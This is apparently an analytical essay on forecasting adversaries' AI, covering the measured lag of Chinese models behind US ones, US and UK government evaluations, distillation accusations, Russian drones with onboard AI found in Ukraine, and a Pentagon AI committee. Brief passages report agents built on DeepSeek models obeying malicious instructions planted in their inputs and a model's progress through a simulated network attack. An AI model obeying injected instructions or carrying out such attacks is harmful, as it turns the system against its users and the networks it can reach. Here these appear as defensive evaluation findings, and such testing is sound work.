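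Many people in Washington had thought China was much further behind in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. These are mostly civilian products, but the same model can draft a memo or look for weaknesses in a network. PLA units have since asked for DeepSeek's models by name. Analysts of Soviet missiles had lacked evidence, whereas anyone could download DeepSeek's models and research papers.

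### The signs before R1

The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article written soon after the release, lists signs that American analysts could have noticed. Since DeepSeek's founding in 2023, Chinese media had published admiring profiles describing its "massive" office of 1,950 square metres and its pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, offered AI developers up to ¥250 million a year (about $34 million) in vouchers for computing time. SemiAnalysis, a private research firm, had also written about DeepSeek several times.

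Some of these signs were weak. An office of 1,950 square metres is about the size of a supermarket, and an analyst who followed the vouchers would have ended up looking at a city whose most obvious AI developer was Alibaba. Many other start-ups also got admiring profiles. In 2024 Chinese journalists often wrote about six "AI tigers", which did not include DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's results were better evidence. In May 2024 it released V2 at a price so low that larger Chinese companies soon cut theirs. In November it released a preview of R1 and reported scores close to those of the early version of o1 that OpenAI had released in September. An analyst who followed only these releases could have warned then that a Chinese rival to o1 was probably months away, and one arrived two months later.

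It was harder to foresee how little computing DeepSeek would need. Washington had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, partly on the assumption that fewer chips would mean weaker models. On an index that the research group Epoch AI uses to compare models, the March 2025 update of DeepSeek's V3 scored about two points below Grok 3, which the American company xAI had released a month earlier. Epoch estimates that Grok 3 took about a hundred times as much computation to train as V3. That comparison is extreme, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was nine months older than the updated V3 and scored lower, took perhaps eight times as much computation as V3. Analysts who judged Chinese models by counting chips would have badly underestimated DeepSeek.

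### What officials have admitted

Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek had surprised them. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot as early as autumn 2024. Most of what the intelligence agencies knew remains classified.

The Cipher Brief's article infers from these facts that the agencies had done some initial research but had not warned anyone what DeepSeek meant for the United States. This is plausible but unproven. An agency may have written a warning that nobody senior read, and an official who ignored a warning has good reason to claim to be surprised. The Pentagon employees may just have been trying out a free chatbot.

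More broadly, the article criticises the agencies for still concentrating on traditional security threats and neglecting economic competition. That focus made DeepSeek easy to miss, because it was a civilian company owned by a hedge fund and made no weapons.

### CSET's watchboard and a complaint to the Senate

*China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) described a prototype warning system two and a half years before R1. The CSET team used public sources, many in Chinese, to build a database of the people, institutions and research behind China's work on "general AI", by which they meant software that can cope with new situations on its own, whether or not it resembles a human mind. The database fed a "watchboard", a monitoring tool with lists of indicators and keywords, meant to help analysts record events in Chinese AI and perhaps forecast them.

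The study described about 30 organisations working on mainstream machine learning, AI modelled on the brain, and devices that connect brains to computers. It listed the research arms of Baidu and Alibaba first. Hannas and colleagues admitted that they might have missed an important development "in a provincial lab or hiding in plain sight".

In *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum* (December 2023), Hannas and Chang complained that no country outside China had a serious, dedicated effort to monitor Chinese science and technology, including work on AGI. Existing efforts were "short-term, sporadic, and forgotten days after they are published". They estimated that the United States had fewer than 100 analysts with the necessary Chinese and technical knowledge, while China had about 100,000 people following foreign science. They wanted a national centre working from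 public sources. Without one, they argued, Washington could not know how much time it had to make its own AI safe.

Both authors had managed this kind of collection for the CIA, so they were recommending their own speciality. But a national commission had reported in 2013 that the agencies mostly ignored rivals' non-military research and made poor use of public information.

DeepSeek did not exist in July 2022, so the original watchboard could not have included it. If someone had kept it up to date, they would almost certainly have added DeepSeek in 2023 or 2024, because CSET selected organisations partly by their published research and declared aims, and DeepSeek had both. But DeepSeek would have been one entry among dozens, and to single it out, an analyst would also have had to compare its models' scores with American ones every few months.

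The proposed centre would have had a better chance, since its staff would have read DeepSeek's papers as they came out. But Hannas and Chang's own statement was partly about other approaches. They noted that some experts considered large language models a dead end, and warned that China's research on alternatives had escaped scrutiny. Their example of a Chinese company following close behind was Kai-Fu Lee's start-up, 01.AI, which gave up training the largest models at about the time R1 came out. They were right that China was catching up quickly with existing methods, and a senator who believed them would have been less surprised in January 2025, though they could not have said which company to watch.

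### Working out a lag in months

After R1, people in Washington often described how far China was behind as a number of months. One widely used source is Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale and adjusts for their difficulty. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

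To calculate such a lag, an analyst takes a new Chinese model's score and looks up when an American model first reached it. Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model on 25 July 2025, and Epoch AI scored it at 145.3. The first American model to reach that score was OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8 and was released on 16 April, so the lag was 100 days.

But OpenAI had announced o3 and published some of its results on 20 December 2024. Counting from that date, the lag is 217 days, or about seven months. The true lag is probably between that figure and the one counted from o3's release, because the version OpenAI announced was not quite the one it released. Both figures leave out the unreleased models that companies in both countries always have.

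The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives the Qwen model a likely range of 141.9 to 148.4. At the top of that range, the model would have beaten xAI's Grok 4, which was then 16 days old, and at the bottom it would have been slightly worse than o1, which was seven months old.

The choice of benchmark can matter just as much. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), measured the model's lag behind the US frontier on two indexes. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives more than half its weight to short coding problems and tasks for AI agents. It was about five months behind on a preliminary calculation of Epoch AI's index, or six if measured between the US and Chinese trend lines.

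Those figures all describe how much earlier an American model reached the same capability. A planner may care more about how long China will take to match today's best American model. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scaling01 projected that this would take 11 months. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of it since February, and counting from then would add six weeks.

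Kimi K3 caused a second round of surprise. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead. But the blogger thezvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the Chinese trend line. Anyone following that trend had little reason to be shocked, and the headline came from rankings in which Kimi K3 did unusually well.

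A lag measured in months is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equalled about 26 days and eight points would equal seven months. But in May 2026 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed closed ones since January by an average of eight points and four months. The two averages are consistent if the best score had recently been rising faster than 14 points a year. A country can therefore fall further behind in capability while its lag in months gets shorter.

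*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest figure, putting Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December 2026. It compares open-weight models with proprietary ones rather than China with the United States, and it puts Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind. The comparison would miss a better model that a Chinese company had kept private.

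Other recent reports seem to disagree. A week earlier, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent in October. Ahmed's figure is a warning about the future, and China Daily's percentage can't be converted into months. On a test with a maximum score, the percentage gap also tends to shrink as the leaders approach that maximum.

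### Testing the models directly

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 ordered the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, to evaluate Chinese frontier models. These evaluations measure particular capabilities, and they are unusually easy to do because CAISI can download the models.

In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates". CAISI is part of his department, so its choice of tests deserves some scrutiny.

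CAISI (2026) used a more careful method when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro that April. It committed to nine benchmarks in advance so that it could not choose them by their results. Two were not public, which made it less likely that DeepSeek had trained on the answers. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

CAISI combined the results by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A model with ability θ has a 1 / (1 + e^(δ−θ)) chance of solving a task with difficulty δ, which is one half when θ and δ are equal. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 got 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 would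 solve half the time.

By this measure, V4 was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about as good as American models that were two months old.

The individual scores show the reason for the difference. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) lists V4's results beside those of GLM-5.2, which Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released in June. The table gives the scores for four of the tests, in per cent.

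| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced school mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74 | 75 | 81 | 90 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 44 | 42 | 78 | 80 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 (estimated) | 39 | 71 | 66 |

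The Chinese models nearly matched the American ones in mathematics, where all four scored close to the maximum, but were far behind on the private software test. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private one is probably better evidence of how a model would handle unfamiliar work. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to an American model released six months earlier, and similar in cyber skills to one released four months earlier.

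Some of CAISI's findings favoured Chinese models. In 2025 it had found a comparable American model cheaper to run than DeepSeek's best, but V4 cost less than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, though it solved only 40 per cent of the tasks on a cyber test where GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent.

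Within a week of Kimi K3's release, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's ability to attack computers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the attack once in ten attempts. In another test, based on 41 weaknesses in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never took full control of a target, while the best American models did so in about 20 cases. None of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot had published for Kimi K3 covered cyber attack.

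### Borrowed capability

On 8 September 2026 American security agencies issued an advisory about distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, reports that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA called the Chinese tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". According to The Next Web, the agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

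If the accusation is right, China's short lag depends partly on American progress, and an analyst can't assume the trend will continue. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate capabilities China develops with its own chips, people and data from those it gets through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. They ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down.

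Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best American and Chinese models both improve by 14 points a year, and that China is seven months, or about eight points, behind. Nine of China's yearly points come from its own work and five from copying American models. If American companies block the copying, every year China falls another five points behind, or about four months. If they instead stop improving their models, China soon has nothing new to copy and needs about 11 months to catch up. China could also be seven months behind today without copying anything, in which case it would catch up in seven months if American companies stopped improving their models.

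Nobody outside the companies knows how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one American official said Washington regarded it as the main reason for China's gains, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Scaling01 found that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, but listed other possible reasons, including that following is easier than leading.

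Kimi K3's poor cyber results may be a sign that it was distilled from an American model. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and The Decoder argued that the results supported such allegations. American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so a company distilling their models would get few good examples to train on. But Moonshot may instead have put little effort into cyber skills, which would produce the same results.

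Distillation matters a great deal for predicting how far China will be from the frontier in 2030, but less for defending a network this year, because a copied ability to break into computers does the same damage as an original one.

### From model rankings to military strength

Rankings of civilian models come closest to measuring military power in cyber attack, because the model itself carries out much of the attack. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

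The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, also warned in 2026 that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in a report that Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) dates to April. They were judging where the technology was heading, not measuring China's progress. Combined with AISI's figures, their warning suggests that if an American company builds such a model, a version that anyone can download may follow within about half a year, which is how long governments would have to repair their networks. But the simulated company in the Kimi K3 test had no defenders, so a real military network should be harder to attack.

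For most other weapons, the rankings are poor evidence. A model's mathematics score doesn't measure whether Heron can detect a submarine under a freighter, which depends on microphones, recordings and crews. The PLA can also download American open-weight models, so it may have better software than Chinese developers produce. But it needs chips to run a model for thousands of users at once, and scaling01 argues that measuring the lag in months understates the American advantage because it ignores the number and quality of chips.

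A high-scoring model may also be unsafe to use. CAISI found in 2025 that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they worked with. Using such an agent in a military command system would give an enemy a way to attack that system. Chinese developers seem to be fixing this weakness, since none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 in 2026 succeeded.

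Armed forces take much longer to adopt a model than a rival company takes to match it. A military that needs one year to put a new model into service can start eight months behind one that needs three years and still finish first. A naval planner choosing submarines for 2034 gains almost nothing from knowing whether China's lag is three months or eight, because both countries will have replaced today's models many times by then.

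## Russian drones with onboard AI, examined in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces shoot down Russian drones in large numbers, and specialists take some of the wrecks apart. Analysts of the PLA have to guess at a product from a request for bids, but these specialists can examine the product itself, though usually in pieces. They can identify the computer, camera and radio, and sometimes they recover the software. As with the MiG-25 that a Soviet pilot flew to Japan, an examination establishes what the machine is made of. It often doesn't show which of the drone's actions were automated, because either a person or a program could have steered it into its target.

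Ukraine's military intelligence directorate publishes many of its findings on the War&Sanctions website. ArmyInform's *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026) reports that one release was meant to strengthen sanctions and limit Russia's access to modern technology. The directorate therefore has a good reason to mention an American chip in the headline, but little reason to reveal how Ukrainian troops respond to the drone.

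### Who steers the Lancet?

The Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that waits in the air for a target and then crashes into it. In February 2024, Ukraine's anti-corruption agency reported that the Lancet's navigation system, battery, optics and engine were all imported (NACP, 2024). The agency said the drone tracked a target and attacked when its operator gave the command.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a December 2023 report on Nvidia Jetson modules found in Lancet drones. A Jetson is a small, fairly cheap computer that can run image-recognition software on the drone itself. Some writers concluded that the Lancet used it to choose targets. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the Lancet as a drone that "independently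 identifies and crashes into targets". In March 2026, however, Ukrainian military intelligence still said that an operator guided the Lancet in real time, and that Russia was trying to add elements of autonomous targeting.

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, goes beyond the drones' parts and draws on Russian documents, more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of Lancets reportedly hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones thought the final manoeuvres looked more like a person's than a computer's, even though hitting such fast targets had suggested computer control. However, a Lancet operator said in an interview that he could switch on a feature called "Ira", which took over in the last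 part of an attack. CSIS linked this to IRRA, software that the Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, uses on civilian drones to look for fires and faulty energy equipment, mainly because the names are similar. Most likely, a person chooses the Lancet's target and software sometimes helps to hit it.

The gap between what was advertised and what was found in the wreckage was wider at Kronshtadt, a Russian company that had been promoting drone swarms since 2021. It said its planned Grom aircraft would manage up to ten smaller drones and reassign their tasks in flight, but in 2024 the Grom was still in development. Ukrainian specialists examined the company's Orion, which was in service, and found ordinary American commercial parts and none of the advanced computing that onboard AI usually needs. CSIS concluded that the Orion was a conventionally piloted drone with some automated help. Kronshtadt's trade-show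 displays would have been a poor basis for forecasting Russian progress in autonomy.

### The V2U's changing radio

The V2U was stronger evidence of real autonomy. Ukrainian intelligence first spotted this small propeller-driven drone at a public event in Kazan in September 2024, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Its first known use in combat was in February 2025. By mid-May Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who had inspected recovered V2Us, said Russia was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day. Nobody outside Russia was sure which company made them.

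On 9 June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published what it had found inside the V2U, a Russian drone. In a statement quoted in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025), the agency said the V2U could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". The drone had a Jetson Orin module, a high-quality camera and a storage drive, which probably held pictures of the ground for navigation. It also had a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, through which an operator could take control.

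The camera and stored pictures are evidence about navigation, and American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already navigating by matching images in the 1980s. The Jetson shows that a V2U could run a program for choosing targets, though Calibre Defence sensibly added that the program has to be trained well. But as long as the drone carried a modem, a wreck could not show whether the program or a person had chosen the target.

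Beskrestnov reported the best-known V2U attack in May 2025. He said seven V2Us had formed a circle over the village of Velykyi Burluk, apparently recognising each other by colours painted on their wings, and then dived at vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market. CSIS treats the attack as evidence that the drones picked their targets and made decisions as a group. But CSIS also reports that V2Us recovered in June and July still contained modems, so an operator may have been involved. Long War Journal was more cautious, noting that the intelligence directorate had not said whether V2Us could work as a swarm.

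Better evidence came from V2U drones recovered in October and November 2025, which had no modem or other external communication system, so nobody could have steered them after launch. They could still have been flying to a preset point, but the onboard computer and reports of image-recognition software make that less plausible as a full explanation. CSIS judged that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

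Radio equipment later reappeared on the V2U. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* shows a modem from a V2U in February 2026. This type of modem lets drones relay signals to one another along a chain and an operator control them in real time.

| Date | What observers learned about the V2U |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | It appears at a public event in Kazan |
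| February 2025 | Russia uses it in combat in the Sumy region |
| 9 June 2025 | Ukraine publishes its contents, including a mobile-phone modem |
| June–July 2025 | Recovered drones still have modems |
| October–November 2025 | Recovered drones have no modem |
| February 2026 | A recovered drone has a Chinese mesh modem |

A published description of the V2U's radio therefore stayed accurate for about four months at most. In June 2025 it was useful to know that the drone depended on a Ukrainian company's phone network, but by November that information would have misled anyone facing the new version.

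The changes also make the overall direction hard to judge. An analyst extrapolating from the 2025 wrecks would have predicted drones with less and less human control, but the next notable find was a new radio. Russia may have added it because the drones performed worse without human control, or may just have wanted the video.

Knowledge of the processor stayed current for much longer. Investigators had found Jetson modules in Lancets by December 2023 and later found them in the V2U. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reported another in a long-range Shahed drone shot down in June 2025. In August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) announced a Jetson Orin in a new cruise missile, the S-71 Monochrome. This time the directorate said only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI, and little more can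 be concluded from the module alone.

On 6 July 2026 a small winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency's summary of a New York Times report, says Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this and several other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. The V2U drones recovered the previous autumn cast doubt on the claim in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) that this drone was the first of its kind.

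### Tracing the parts

Once specialists have identified a part, investigators try to work out how it reached Russia. By March 2026 the War&Sanctions database listed 5,534 foreign components from 190 Russian weapons, with makers' names, countries of origin and links to the networks that bought them, according to DroneXL (2026). UNITED24 Media reported that the V2U's examiners named three suppliers, one Russian and two Chinese, within days of the June 2025 release. Governments can use such names to decide whom to sanction, and companies can use them to find out which distributor broke the rules.

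Investigators can misidentify a component even when they physically have it. Ukrainian intelligence identified the V2U's Chinese circuit board as a Leetop A203, while Long War Journal and CSIS call it an A603. An investigator needs the correct model to ask the maker for its sales records.

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that Jetson Orin modules were consumer products for students, developers and start-ups, that it did not sell them in Russia, and that it would cut off any distributor that violated export controls. There is no reason to doubt this, but the control is hard to enforce because a buyer can get the modules by posing as a start-up and using a forwarding address.

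Analysts disagree about which country matters most as a source of parts. Ukrainian specialists found that the great majority of the V2U's parts came from China. CSIS identified 705 parts from Russian drones that could help to run AI (processors, memory and sensors) and found that companies based in the United States made more than half of them, while Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent. Both findings can be true, since China made the V2U's motor and batteries, and traders in China and Hong Kong pass on chips that Western companies designed. A sanctions official would therefore target these traders as well as the chip companies. CSIS's percentages should be read with care because the researchers included every processor that could in theory support AI, and they counted catalogue entries, which gives a rare module the same weight as a chip that Russia uses by the thousand.

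The Jetson's reappearance over more than two and a half years is good evidence that sanctions have not cut Russia off. It does not show that they achieved nothing, because they may have raised prices or delayed deliveries. Examining wrecks in Ukraine also can't reveal any drones that Russia couldn't build for lack of chips.

### Defences against a drone without a radio

Jamming breaks a drone's link to its operator or satellites, so it does little against a drone that uses neither. Ukraine also shoots V2Us down with interceptor drones. Militarnyi's *‘Dronefall’ has reached the latest Russian V2U drones* describes how a Ukrainian interceptor project extended its work to V2Us, and Ukrainian volunteers published pictures of interceptions in June 2025. Beskrestnov reported the same month that the Russians had started training the V2U to dodge. Still, an interceptor can hit a drone with or without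 a modem, so this defence depended less on the finding that went out of date in the autumn.

Connecting a purchase to a particular wrecked drone is harder. Interceptors are also useful against Russian reconnaissance drones and Shaheds, and Ukraine would probably have bought them even if the V2U had never flown. The examinations more plausibly affected the mix of defences, by giving commanders a reason to rely less on jammers.

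The people who had the wrecks also wanted forecasts. At a defence conference in Kyiv in September 2026, Maria Berlinska, who heads the drone project Victory Drones, said that technology at the front could change within several months. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*, she called for engineers to predict Russian developments six months to a year ahead, so that the state could spend money before the threat arrived. She was asking for trajectory-based intelligence, but over a much shorter period than a navy uses for submarines.

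### What the wrecks left out

Beskrestnov has described a forecast he got wrong. Intelligence officers told him that Russia was negotiating with a Chinese factory for hundreds of thousands of mesh modems, and he thought the number unrealistic. By February 2026, he said, the Russians were using the modems "everywhere". Examining wrecked drones could not have warned him, because the modems were not yet in any drones. He had a warning in the officers' report, but his expert knowledge of the existing drones seems to have made him discount it.

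Wrecks also don't show how many drones Russia means to build. The Molniya, a foam-and-plywood drone that volunteers designed in garages, reached the front in 2024. After an operator locks on to a target, a simple AI program follows the moving shape, even if the radio link fails. An early Molniya reportedly cost about $300, against roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. An engineer comparing the two would have found the Lancet far more impressive. But the Russian state paid to mass-produce the Molniya, and in September 2025 Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets.

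Published plans fill part of this gap. A draft Russian strategy sets targets of about 130,000 unmanned aircraft a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035, and the government wants to raise national computing capacity almost fourteenfold by 2030. These figures are goals, and Kronshtadt's case shows that such goals can be a poor guide to results. The ten-year weapons plan would reveal more about the armed forces, but it is secret.

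Patents and letters are better sources than wrecks for learning about the next design. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, describes a Moscow researcher who spoke in 2022 about drone cameras and navigation without GPS. He was later named on patents for recognising military vehicles automatically and guiding aircraft. The study also reports that the co-founder of a drone company told the Russian defence ministry in 2023 about talks on a guidance system for small attack drones. Either sign could have alerted an analyst well before the first V2U crashed in Ukraine, though it would not have identified the V2U. Wrecks occasionally contain clues to future designs too. Software recovered from V2Us suggested that engineers were working on a version to carry supplies.

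Wrecked drones are better evidence of Russia's dependence on foreign chips than of any other long-term question, provided enough of them are examined. A single drone shows what its builders could get that year. In August 2026, after two years of running its database, Ukrainian military intelligence said Russia still could not fully replace foreign high-tech parts. In November, UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* reported 93 foreign electronic components in another new design. The agency has an interest in this conclusion because it wants tougher sanctions, but the parts support it. They can't show whether Russia will still depend on foreign chips in 2030. Builders may also choose an American chip because it is better and easy enough to smuggle, while keeping a worse Russian one in reserve.

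### Does a smaller war speed up a bigger race?

Kempkey and colleagues argue that wars like the one in Ukraine speed up military competition between great powers, because combat shows that a weapon works, allies share the design, and rivals elsewhere feel they must match it. They regard the first part of this argument, that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, as close to certain. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea already exchange battlefield lessons, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. CSIS cites reports that in 2026 Iran attacked the United Arab Emirates with Russian-built Shahed-type drones, a design Iran had originally supplied to Russia.

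They are much less sure that this makes a war between great powers more likely, and call the increase "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". Cheap drones have inflicted ruinous losses on massed armoured attacks in Ukraine, and a technology that favours defenders should calm a rivalry. They cite the defence scholar Paul Scharre, who doubts that "arms race" is the right term because military AI spending falls far short of the abnormal growth seen in past races. Many armies would be buying autonomous weapons even without the example of Ukraine.

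The opposing view is that accurate knowledge prevents overreaction. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the main reason, arguing that policymakers who are unsure what AI weapons can do may overestimate them for fear of investing too little. Examining wrecks should help prevent this. It showed that the Orion was an ordinary piloted drone and that the Lancet's operator still mattered, so a government that had planned against Kronshtadt's swarms could have saved its money. The same paper overestimates the Lancet, which shows how easily such errors spread, even among people warning about them.

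An accurate assessment of a foreign weapon reduces alarm only if the weapon is less dangerous than rumoured. Russia's Molniya drone is cheap, crude and effective, so an army that understands it correctly has a good reason to buy something similar. CSIS's study is among the most careful about the limits of Russian drones, yet it still recommends that the United States build a national system for developing autonomous drones, from schools to test ranges.

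The two effects also reach different governments. Ukrainian findings correct mistakes about Russia, which mostly helps Ukraine and its allies. Every government, including those in Washington and Beijing, can see from the war that autonomous drones work, but neither of those two learns from it what the other has built. An American planner who has read every Ukrainian report on the V2U still has to judge Chinese drones from procurement notices and state television. On balance, the war has probably sped up the competition between the United States and China, though no one knows by how much.

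## What the US Congress has told agencies to track, 2025 to 2026

Ukrainian specialists examine the wreckage that falls near them, but agencies that watch China have none, so somebody has to decide what they should look for. Since 2025, members of Congress have tried to make some of those decisions. In December 2025 they ordered a committee of senior Pentagon officials to assess where America's adversaries are heading with AI. Six months later Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, proposed a permanent team to catalogue China's military AI programmes. The committee's orders lean towards judging the overall direction and Harrigan's proposal towards tracking particular capabilities, but each includes some of both.

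### A committee to study trajectories

Senator Mike Rounds proposed the committee in a July 2025 bill, published on GovInfo, as the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Steering Committee. The annual defence act, which became law that December, named it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. An earlier version of the act had defined AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence at most mental tasks. Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that the final text leaves the term undefined, so the committee can decide what it is looking for.

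AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, lists the committee's duties. The committee must assess adversaries' "possible technological, operational, and doctrinal trajectories" in using AI, including any attempt to build AGI. For Heron, the submarine-hunting AI in the invented strait, that would mean assessing how good the software might become, how the navy would use it, and what instructions the navy's manuals would contain for captains.

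Congress asked for possible trajectories, which lets the committee describe several futures instead of making a single forecast. But the law sets no dates beyond "various time horizons" and requires no indicators. Unless the committee adds specific dates and indicators, nobody will be able to check in 2030 whether it was right.

Another of the committee's duties is to analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop defences against it. This is closer to capability-specific work, because it is hard to do without knowing roughly how adversaries' systems work. The committee must also forecast developments in AI generally, from frontier models to new chip designs, and study what would happen if the Pentagon put advanced AI on its own networks. If the committee did all of this well, it would come close to producing a net assessment, because it would have studied both sides.

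### Who sits on it, and what they can buy

The law names 13 officials to the committee. Its co-chairs are the deputy secretary of defense, who usually runs the Pentagon's budget process, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The members include the deputy heads of the armed services, the Pentagon's chiefs of purchasing, research and finance, and its chief digital and AI officer. The vice chairman and most of the service deputies also sat on the council that oversaw the old joint process for setting weapons requirements. Of the 13, only the under secretary for intelligence and security has intelligence as a main job.

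A forecast that convinced these people could therefore change a great deal of spending, though the law itself connects forecasts to spending more loosely. It requires broad estimates of the money, staff and infrastructure the Pentagon needs for AI, and measurable goals to guide its budgets. But both requirements are part of planning the Pentagon's own adoption of AI. Congress did not ask how a forecast about China should change the budget.

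The report will also come too late to change much of the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2028. It is due on 31 January 2027, the day before the president's full request is legally due, and the Pentagon will have settled nearly all of its part by then. The findings could still influence the 2029 budget, which officials will prepare during 2027, before the committee ends on 31 December.

Congress told the Pentagon to form the committee by 1 April 2026. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reported that by 30 June no public document showed whether the Pentagon had formed the committee on time or whether the committee had met. That is weak evidence of a delay, since the law did not require an announcement. But the committee has no staff or budget of its own and needs to meet only once every three months. At that rate, even a punctual start would allow just three or four meetings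 before the report. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will send subordinates, who will write something that satisfies Congress and postpone the difficult disagreements. The Pentagon has to publish the unclassified part of the report, which should make it easier to tell whether that happened.

Senator Jim Banks of Indiana had tried to give the committee more definite questions in a letter to the defense secretary, reproduced in his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). He wrote that DeepSeek had surprised much of the national security community. He asked which Chinese companies and scientists matter most, how large the gap between US and Chinese models is, and what information would make that estimate more precise. He also wanted the committee to set intelligence requirements, which tell agencies what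 to collect, and asked for a briefing within 60 days.

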